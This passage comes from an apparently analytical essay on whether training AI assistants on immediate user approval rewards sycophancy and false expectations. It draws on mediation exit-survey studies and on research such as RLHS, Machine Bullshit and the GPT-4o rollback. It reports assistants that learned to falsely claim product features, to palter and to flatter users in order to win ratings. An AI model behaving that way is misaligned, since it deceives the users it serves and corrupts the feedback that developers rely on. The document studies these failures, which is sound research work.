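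Both reports compare the people who stayed with those who dropped out and conclude that the two groups were substantially alike, because most of the characteristics they tested were similar. But some of the differences concern the experience that an exit survey measures. In the day-of-trial study, people who felt that the mediator had listened to and understood them were more likely to take part in the follow-up, but those who had become more confident about talking to the other side were less likely to. In the child access study, parents who left more hopeful about working together were more likely to take part. It is hard to tell which way the dropouts bias the results, and knowing that the two groups had similar ages or case types does not answer that question.

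### What the mediator did and what happened later

The Maryland studies are still valuable because they can trace both early and late results back to what happened in the sessions. Lorig Charkoudian led both studies, as well as the Maryland comparison of ADR with trial. The day-of-trial study covered 116 cases, including small claims and landlord-tenant disputes. Some of these cases went to settlement conferences instead of mediation. The child access study covered 135 cases in which parents were contesting custody or visits for the first time.

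Observers trained until they agreed with each other at least 80% of the time, then sat in on each session and classified what the mediator said. Charkoudian then used factor analysis to group behaviours that tended to occur together.

Eliciting means asking the parties for solutions, summarising their ideas and checking how those would work. Reflecting means repeating back the feelings and interests the parties have expressed. Offering opinions means that mediators give their own views and solutions. Directing means that they enforce rules of behaviour, explain one side to the other or support one side's ideas. A caucus is a private meeting with one side.

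Participants answered questions before and after the session, and again by telephone an average of about four months later in the day-of-trial study and seven in the child access study. The researchers also checked court files after 12 months. The analysis adjusted for factors such as the parties' attitudes beforehand, earlier calls to the police and whether the parties reached an agreement. In the table, "no clear effect" means the researchers found no statistically significant effect.

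| In the session | Day of trial, at exit | Day of trial, later | Child access, at exit | Child access, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More eliciting | More mutual understanding, less pressure, more agreements | New approach to conflict, fewer returns to court | More mutual understanding, more agreements | No clear effect |
| More reflecting | More confidence in being able to talk and make a difference | No clear effect | More belief in working together, but fewer agreements | Better able to talk and work as a team |
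| More opinions from the mediator | No clear effect | Less satisfied, outcome working less well | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More directing | Not a separate group | Not a separate group | Lower ratings of the mediator | More hostile court motions |
| More time in caucus | More pressure, less satisfaction | Less regard for the other side, more returns to court | Higher ratings of the mediator, but less hope | No clear effect |
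| An agreement | More satisfaction | No clear effect | More satisfaction | No clear effect |

The last row probably explains much of why exit satisfaction is a weak predictor. People who reach an agreement leave happier, and they have good reason to be pleased about avoiding a trial, whether or not the terms will last. But agreement was not significantly linked to any later measure in either study.

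According to the recommendations in the day-of-trial study, people who reach agreements are less likely to return to court. The study's analysis of court files points in that direction, but a result at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time if there were no link, so it falls short of the usual 5% standard. The earlier Maryland comparison of ADR with trial supports the claim better.

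A court that judged its mediators only by parents' ratings of them would mistake caucusing, in which the mediator meets privately with each parent, for a success. Parents who spent more time in these meetings were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and did not take sides. But they also left with less hope and less belief that they could work with the other parent, whom they would have to deal with for years.

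In the day-of-trial study, by contrast, more time in caucus was associated with both lower satisfaction on the day and more returns to court within a year, so low scores on the exit form would have been a fair warning. Each extra tenth of the session in caucus was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of a return, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 1.1 to 2.8. The adjustments may not have fully accounted for mediators' tendency to separate people who are already shouting at each other. Pruitt suggests another explanation from the New York cases, where disputants in caucus were very hostile about each other and did little joint problem solving.

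Opinions from the mediator, by contrast, had no detectable effect on the day, but months later people whose mediators had offered more of them were less satisfied, less likely to recommend the process and less likely to say that the outcome was working. An exit survey would have missed this. Parties with the busiest mediators were less likely to say on the day that they had understood each other, yet their cases later returned to court somewhat less often, although that last result is only just statistically significant.

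The two studies differ on which good practice has lasting links to outcomes. Eliciting was linked to later outcomes only in the day-of-trial study, and reflecting only in the child access study. Perhaps parents who must keep talking to each other gain more from being understood, while people arguing over a debt gain more from terms they devised themselves. The difference may also be chance. The child access report tested five features of the session against nine later outcomes. About two of those 45 tests should appear significant by chance, and four did, including two closely related counts of court motions. The day-of-trial study has stronger results, with six of 24 significant where chance would produce about one.

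This evidence supports a fairly mild form of premise 2 of the argument about AI assistants, that approval can diverge from later benefit. Satisfaction at exit seems to depend on some things that don't make a settlement last, such as relief at having an agreement, and not on some things that do. However, none of these studies found that happier parties had less durable settlements, so the problem looks less serious than the one Sharma and colleagues found in users' ratings of Claude.

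### What to ask people as they leave

A court that wants settlements to last should, for both practical and statistical reasons, ask less about the mediator and more about what happened between the parties. In the day-of-trial study, ratings of the mediator on "treated me with respect" averaged 4.33 out of 5 and varied little. Ratings for "The other person listened to me" averaged 3.30 and varied much more, so they could better distinguish good sessions from bad ones.

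Some other questions in the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' survey are also worth including, namely whether the parties controlled the decisions together and whether the mediator pressed them to agree. Answers to these questions varied with eliciting, which was associated with fewer returns to court. The survey's combined measure of satisfaction, fairness and workable terms did not vary significantly with eliciting. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is much more like that general measure than like the specific questions.

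It also helps to ask the same question before and after the session. A father who already believed he could talk to his former wife gives the same exit answer as one who came to believe it that afternoon. Only a change between the two answers is evidence of the session's effect, and the harm from caucusing in custody cases appeared in this kind of comparison.

Willingness to recommend mediation is a poor measure of whether a settlement lasts. When the day-of-trial researchers telephoned people months later, they still rated their likelihood of recommending mediation at 4.27 out of 5 on average, but rated how well the outcome was working at 3.23. People can reasonably recommend a process that was better than a trial, even if it did not solve their problem.

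In the North Carolina study, complainants who were more committed to solving the problem were less satisfied with how their case went. A low satisfaction score may therefore come from someone who took the dispute seriously and wanted more from the session, and who may be no less likely to keep the agreement.

Courts can keep asking how confident people are that both sides will follow the agreement, as long as they later check the answers. Asking what could go wrong would probably be more informative than asking for another rating, because a party might write "he gets paid on the 15th and the money is due on the 1st," a problem the mediator can still fix. No study described here has tested that question, and the New York result on clear and workable terms gives reason not to expect too much of it.

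The most valuable items on the form may be a telephone number, permission to call and the case number. With these, a court can match each person's answers to a later interview, or to the court file if nobody picks up. About 200 matched cases would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 for a single question. A busy court could collect that many in a few months, then drop the questions that don't predict a lasting settlement.

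## How training on immediate approval can reward false expectations

Training an assistant on users' approval changes its behavior, and the change can be much larger than the preference that caused it.

### How training amplifies a preference

A preference model gives each answer a score, or reward, written r. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

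P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula fits people's choices as closely as possible.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for an 8K television, but the shop sells none. Customers rate the false answer "this one meets your needs" at 4.5 out of 5 and the honest answer "none of these do" at 3.5. If the ratings serve directly as rewards, the false answer wins with probability 0.73.

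Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × r)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the chatbot originally gave the false answer 20% of the time and the honest one 80%. A one-point lead raises the share of false answers to 40% when β is 1, to 83% when β is 3 and to 97% when β is 5. So even though the honest answer won more than a quarter of the comparisons, a strongly optimised chatbot would hardly ever give it.

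The same process makes honest answers more common if they score higher. It has little effect when the original model almost never gives the false answer, because training then has few false answers to reinforce.

Average scores don't always predict how strong training will change a model's answers. Suppose every honest answer scores 2, while one in 100 flattering answers scores 6 and the rest score 0. Training makes flattery rarer when its strength, β, is 1, but multiplies the odds of flattery by about 30 when β is 2, because the rare answer that scores 6 then outweighs all the others.

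Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers optimised for reward by sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

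### Do people really prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier study that looked for the cause of sycophancy in raters' choices. It analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The researchers then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error scored much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Training to maximise this model's scores increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

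A newer analysis suggests a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They had an AI grader assess the users' claims and the answers in three collections of human choices. In the Anthropic collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was smaller in the other two collections, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

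The collections differed most on mistaken claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values across five countries, it had a two-point disadvantage. Approval therefore depends partly on who rates the answers and what developers ask them to judge. Better instructions to raters might remove much of the bias towards agreement, but they would help less in the television example, where the customer has no mistaken opinion to flatter and can't check the claim.

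### A rating given at once contains a forecast

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of that problem. The value of advice usually depends on what happens after the person acts on it, so someone who rates it immediately has to predict the outcome. The advice influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by improving the outcome or by making the person more optimistic about it, and a reward based on the rating doesn't distinguish between the two.

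Their formal version compares two values. Foresight value is how well the person expects things to go, given what they believe after the conversation. Hindsight value is how well things should go, given the same decision but an estimate of the facts that doesn't depend on the conversation. In simplified notation:

Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

Hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "the television has 8K", and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the benefit the person would get from their later decision if s were true. The person's probability for s is b(s | z), while w(s) is the probability from a separate model of the world. The conversation affects both values by influencing the decision, but it affects only foresight value by influencing the beliefs used to judge that decision.

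Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely says that the set has 8K, the customer is 95% sure that it does and buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is −1 if the world model includes the fact that the set lacks 8K. If the assistant answers honestly, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. The lie therefore earns a higher reward than the honest answer when the reward is based on foresight, and a lower one when it is based on hindsight.

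In the earlier example, the customer who bought the television might lower their rating from 4.5 to 1.5 after switching it on, while the customer who heard the truth keeps theirs at 3.5. The table shows how this changes the training signal for a chatbot that again starts out giving the false answer 20% of the time.

| When customers rate | False answer | Honest answer | Chance that the false answer wins | False answers after training, β = 3 |
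|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 83% |
| After the purchase | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.12 | Less than 0.1% |

Letting real people make bad purchases to collect better ratings would be slow and sometimes unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate what the person does next and what follows, then show this simulated outcome to the evaluator before asking for a rating. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

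They argue that the simulation can help even when it is inaccurate, because the assistant can't improve its reward by misleading the simulator. The example supports this only if the error isn't too large. If the world model put the chance of 8K at 30%, the hindsight value of buying would be −0.4, and the honest answer would still earn more reward. At 60% it would be +0.2, and training would reward the false assurance, even though the assistant couldn't have caused the world model's error.

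The mathematical guarantee also depends on how far ahead the evaluator sees. Each step into the future multiplies the weight of a benefit by a factor γ, so an evaluator who sees N steps ahead can miss up to γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. If γ is 0.9 a month, that share is 48% after six months and 7% after two years. A short look ahead is enough for choosing a television, but it could miss most of what matters in a career decision.

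### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated advice settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and a choice of online courses. In each, the assistant advised on three options with different prices and eight features, some of which the shop's information left unspecified. Only the assistant could see this information. The customer needed one particular feature and, in some versions, wanted the lowest price.

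The measure of benefit, called true utility, was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

The assistants were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations provided better service. It made this judgment right after the conversation for one version of each assistant, but for the other it first received some information about the outcome, in most tests only about the option the customer had chosen.

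In the marketplace, Llama 2 trained on immediate judgements reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no customer's utility can be below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, which was worse for them than buying nothing. Hindsight training produced higher utility (0.18) but lower satisfaction (0.41), so a developer who compared only the satisfaction ratings would have released the harmful version.

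The smaller assistant could also act as its own world model. Its simulations were less accurate, but utility still reached 0.12, which supports the claim that an imperfect simulation can be useful.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to a version of Llama 3 trained with or without hindsight. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked about the options, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

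| Average result | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants are nearly tied in the first row, yet regret was almost three times as common with the first assistant. Immediate ratings correlated with utility among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not significantly among those who used the first. With about 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.28. Still, the result suggests that approval is more informative when the assistant is honest, so training on approval may make approval less useful to developers for checking the results of that training.

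### What the training changed

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, compared what Llama 3 told customers before and after training on immediate satisfaction. The results suggest that the assistants made false claims for some reason other than training having left them confused about the products.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | Claimed it after training |
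|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was about 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature when it was present as when it was absent. Afterwards the ratio was about 1.4, so a customer learned very little from hearing "yes".

The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions and used the probability of each answer to estimate what the model represented as true. After training, the assistant's claims matched these estimates much less closely. Training therefore changed what the assistant reported more than it changed the information the assistant had available.

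Some of the misleading answers were paltering, which means using only true statements to give a false impression, for example by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common after training and was associated with a larger loss of utility than before. A developer who only checked each sentence for accuracy would miss it.

### How far the experiments carry over

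Both studies trained small models from 2023 and 2024, with satisfaction as the only goal. They show that the mechanism can work, but not how large its effect is in a current assistant, which developers train for many other goals as well.

The choices were artificial too. The researchers had assigned the requirement, and it was easy to check whether a television had 8K, so they knew what counted as success. The participants didn't spend their own money on the products. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, so the hindsight rating came only minutes after the first one. Participants also learned exactly the fact that determined most of the utility score. Real outcomes rarely arrive so soon or with such a clear explanation.

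An AI model supplied all the judgements used in training. To check its judgement, Liang and colleagues asked people to judge ten scenarios, with 30 people for each, and the model agreed with the majority every time. This is reassuring for shopping decisions, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and it is much easier to judge whether someone bought the right dishwasher than whether they should have left a job.

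In one published failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and had no reason to complain, because they later learned only about the machine they had chosen. Hindsight can reveal that a product lacks a promised feature without revealing a better option that the assistant never mentioned.

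### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of user approval affecting a public assistant. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday as a quick fix, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

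In its fuller account a few days later, OpenAI was more cautious about the cause. The new reward based on users' ratings was one of several changes, including others to memory and data freshness, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards agreement, but it called this an early assessment and published no test that removed only the ratings. It also defended the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

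The tests before release had a similar weakness. The trial with a small group of users measured thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. If flattery improves all of these results, a more flattering model will look like a better one. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add one that does and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

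The episode is only weak evidence that training on immediate approval rewards false expectations. Flattery can please people without changing what they expect to happen, and OpenAI did not report what happened to users who acted on the model's advice. Field studies of users are a better source on those outcomes.

### Training with many signals

The main objection to this argument is that no major developer trains an assistant on approval alone. If the other training signals penalise a false answer heavily enough, user approval won't reinforce it.

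Other training signals can outweigh approval, but only if they score the honest answer higher than the false one. Suppose the approval score favours the false answer by one point and an accuracy score favours the honest one by two. The false answer then wins only if approval makes up more than two-thirds of the total weight. But if the accuracy check scores the two answers equally, and no other signal separates them, any weight on approval favours the false one.

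*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, provides unusually direct evidence on mixed rewards. Researchers trained a model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened about once in 1,000 messages. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, changing only the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Randomly assigned users tried each version.

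| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the training encouraged the chatbot to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, even though training still rewarded both. This experiment supports premise 1, that approval signals shape assistants, better than the GPT-4o episode does, because the researchers changed one weight and reported the results.

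Polite users can also mislead an automated judge. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model practised shopping tasks with simulated users and learned from the attempts that a judge counted as successful based on the users' reactions. On the first night of three of the five runs, the judge counted a few failed attempts as successes because users had warmly thanked the model for its effort before leaving without what they wanted. Those three runs collapsed within a day and never recovered, because almost everything the model learned afterwards came from failed attempts.

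Replacing human raters with AI graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony instructions favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 values likely to encourage inappropriate agreement and trained a small model on each, once with instructions that emphasised the value and once with instructions that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. This effect was modest, and 20 randomly chosen values showed no consistent difference in either direction.

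In the shopping experiments, a more basic limit was the evidence available to the grader. The grader was already an AI model, and it rewarded false assurances because it saw only the conversation, as a human rater would have. A more capable grader with access to the product information would catch the lie about the television.

Tests of computer code provide much better evidence than immediate approval, because they run the program and show the result within seconds. False expectations are therefore less of a danger in programming, at least for faults the tests cover. No such test exists for a message to an estranged sister, so any grader, human or AI, has to guess from the draft how she will react.

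## What happens to AI users after they approve of an answer

Researchers can check whether an assistant's help did people any good by following up with them after they have used it. Premise 2 is that people sometimes approve of help that does them no good or harms them. Testing it requires measuring both what users thought of the help at first and what happened to them later. Few studies measure both, and most of those compare groups, so they can show that a version people like better leaves them worse off, but not that the individuals who liked it most fared worst.

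### Personal advice, two to three weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a trial to see what people do with a chatbot's personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked about hobbies. The researchers measured well-being before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, so dropout is a much smaller worry than in the mediation studies.

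At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. People did not become noticeably more careful when the advice was more consequential, harder to reverse or more time-consuming. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it.

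Right after the conversation, participants also rated the advice, including how concrete, safe and valuable it was, and said whether they intended to follow it. Their stated intention predicted well whether they later reported following it. Once the analysis accounted for intention, the ratings of value, safety and concreteness did not clearly improve the prediction. A developer who wants to know which advice people will act on should therefore ask users whether they intend to follow it, instead of relying on a general rating. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot had flattered them more, although the researchers did not deliberately vary flattery.

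The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and other aspects of well-being into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.15. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting benefit was probably small.

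So the early measurement made the advice look worse than it turned out to be, which shows that a delayed measurement can raise an assessment as well as lower it. Talking about a failing relationship may bring it to mind more than talking about gardening does, and the effect wears off. The paper also reports that the conversations in general boosted well-being temporarily, so the advice group's well-being may have risen less rather than fallen. A developer who measured only mood at the end of a session would have steered the assistant away from people's problems because of an effect that didn't last.

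People who said they had followed the advice thought it had helped them. Their ratings of how much better it had made them feel were about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those of people who had not followed it. But the gap was the same size in the hobby group, so people who act on suggestions may simply be more willing to change their lives, or more likely to report good results, whatever the suggestion is about.

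The advice may still have been useful. The comparison group also had a friendly conversation with the same AI, which may have helped them too. The well-being score can also miss benefits of good advice. Someone who took the chatbot's suggestion to have a mole checked could gain a great deal without feeling any less anxious three weeks later. People in the trial readily followed the advice and felt helped by it, but their well-being did not detectably improve more than the comparison group's. This is evidence for the milder half of premise 2, that people approve of help that does them no good. It is not evidence of harm. Between 6% and 8% of participants moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety, but the rates were similar in every group, including the one that discussed hobbies.

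Giving GPT-4o information about the participants made a small lasting difference. When it had their questionnaire answers and personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it had none. The group whose information it had also scored 0.05 points higher on well-being at the follow-up, but did no better than people who had talked about hobbies.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

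In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) deliberately made one version of an assistant more pleasing than the others, which the UK trial had not set out to do. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to a group that used no AI. The sycophantic version affirmed whatever the user thought. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questioned the user's reasoning. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

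The sycophantic version scored better on nearly every immediate measure. People found conversations with it more helpful, felt better afterward, felt more understood and were more inclined to act on its suggestions. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

However, they were less satisfied with their real social contact, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version. The difference is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the user of the neutral version would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

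The researchers' explanation is that an assistant that affirms everything makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. On average, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the neutral chatbot, but only 0.13 points more understood than by the sycophantic one. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. This explanation is reasonable but unproven, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot and not the feeling of being understood. They also tested a rival explanation, that flattery turns users against the person they are quarrelling with, and found no such effect after one conversation in a separate study of 1,099 people.

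This conclusion needs several caveats. The researchers had planned to examine social satisfaction, but only as an exploratory measure. They found no effect on some of their main outcomes, including intellectual humility and how well people felt other humans understood them. Emotional well-being did not differ between the versions either. The group without an AI completed only the first and last surveys, so the weekly surveys cannot show whether flattery lowered social satisfaction or the neutral assistant raised it. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, because uncritical support is most likely to do harm there.

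Still, the argument depends on results of this type, and the mediation studies never produced one. In those studies, satisfaction weakly predicted which settlements would last, but happier parties did not have worse settlements. Here the researchers randomly assigned the assistant, and the version that people rated more highly left them slightly less content with the people around them. A company that compared the two versions by users' ratings would release the sycophantic one. The human test of hindsight training found a similar gap between ratings and outcomes over a few minutes of shopping, and this trial extends that finding to weeks and to people's own problems.

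In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance, though nearly half the participants chose one of the other two. Those who chose the sycophantic version were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So a choice between two answers, the approval signal that developers have relied on most, can reflect how easy a conversation felt more than how useful it was.

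Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, one had the answers to a long questionnaire about the user, and one had neither. Repeated exposure had more effect on how competent, useful and close people found the model than whether it had information about them. A developer might therefore credit a new feature for a week's change in ratings that came from users getting used to the assistant.

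None of these trials reproduces the assistants people use in everyday life. The British researchers used a second model to catch and replace potentially harmful replies, which they estimate protected 22 participants. The DeepMind team rewrote its model's instructions after a pilot in which the model sometimes made conversations more emotional. These precautions were right, but they make the assistants look safer than they would be without them. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, instructed a model to be sycophantic. For comparison, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on examples of the situations that had led to sycophancy, which halved the rate for relationship guidance compared with Opus 4.6.

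### Thumbs-up ratings from people who had already acted

The researchers in these trials paid volunteers and told them what to talk about, whereas Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary users of Claude. Their results on approval come from 563,612 conversations, dating from October 2024 to November 2025, in which a user had clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. Summaries of the study can suggest that these results come from the 1.5 million conversations sampled in December 2025, which are a separate set.

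Users rated conversations with the potential for distortion positively more often than that baseline. The share of positive ratings was substantially below the baseline when the conversation also contained signs that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that was not theirs, but it stayed above the baseline when users had taken on a false belief. The paper plots these rates on a chart, so the direction of each difference is clearer than its size.

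Anthropic's summary of the research describes the drop in ratings as a reversal, in which people like these conversations in the moment but rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them. The later ratings are close to hindsight ratings from real users, but part of the reversal comes from the method. An AI model classified a conversation as regretted because the user expressed regret in it, and someone who has just typed "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. So the result confirms that disappointed users give bad ratings when they come back.

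Such returns are rare. In the December sample, about 270 conversations (0.018%) contained signs that a user had taken an action that did not fit their values, and about 720 (0.048%) contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds.

A later rating may not expose a false belief, because the user can interpret a bad outcome as evidence for it. A user who sends their sister an offensive message usually gets a reply and learns that something went wrong. But if a user confronts a colleague about secret surveillance that isn't happening and the colleague cuts off contact, the user may take this as further proof of the surveillance.

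### Who clicks the button

Few people rate a conversation, and those who do are not a random sample. People are probably more likely to rate an answer when it was unusually good or bad. This can make ratings differ even when there is no difference in how people felt.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users ask an AI about spreadsheets and 1,000 ask about relationships. In each group, 700 are pleased with the answer and 300 are not. Among the spreadsheet users, one in 100 of the pleased and one in 50 of the displeased rate the answer, which gives seven positive ratings and six negative ones, or 54% positive. If the pleased relationship users are grateful enough to rate as often as the displeased, at one in 50, there are 14 positive ratings and six negative ones, or 70% positive. The relationship advice looks more popular, even though it pleased the same number of users.

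Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern in their data held across subject areas, so this example is less of a concern. Timing is harder to rule out. The share of positive ratings rose from 74% in the last three months of 2024 to 83% between June and October 2025. Over the same period, the share of conversations with the potential for distortion also rose, most sharply after May 2025. Ordinary conversations drawn only from those later months would therefore score about three points above the baseline for the whole period, so timing could explain some of the apparent preference for troubling conversations. Comparing conversations within the same month would show whether it does.

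For these reasons, the feedback data are weaker evidence for premise 2 than the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, even though the dataset is far larger. The data are valuable mainly because they come from real use and point in the same direction as the trial.

### The same answer, rated twice

All the comparisons so far are between groups or between conversations. A small browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared early and later ratings of the same conversation. Its eight participants rated 71 of the 182 captured conversations twice, and the table covers those 71.

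| What participants rated | Rating rose | Rating fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | 17 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 31 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | 48 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 56 |

Nearly every kind of rating became less favourable on average, and every change in the clarity and harm ratings was for the worse. Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, but the study reports a p-value of 0.068 for this change, which is not statistically significant. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, 29 falls and no rises would happen by chance about once in 540 million tries. The reported p-value is probably much higher because a few participants made most of the changes, and one person who grows more critical can lower a dozen ratings. The fall in trust was the only significant change, and its p-value of 0.045 was just below the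 usual threshold of 0.05. With five measures to test, the chance that at least one falls below that threshold when nothing has really changed is roughly one in five.

The interviews show more about why people revised their views. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe, found parts of it confusing, turned to YouTube and ended up with less food than expected. Another discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several research papers and decided that the chatbot's answer had been more relevant and accurate than it first seemed. Both had learned something they couldn't have known when they read the answer.

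The table also shows that participants left 48 of the 71 accuracy ratings unchanged. Most of the captured conversations were about homework, where a student can often check an answer on the spot. Only a few were about relationships, where the other studies suggest opinions would change most. The 111 conversations that never led to a second rating may also differ from the 71 that did, because a follow-up depended on a related email arriving.

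### Learning and work

In education and paid work, researchers can check people's opinions of AI help against test scores or the time a task takes. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. The pupils practised mathematics with a plain chat interface to GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints, or with only their books and notes. They then took a test without AI.

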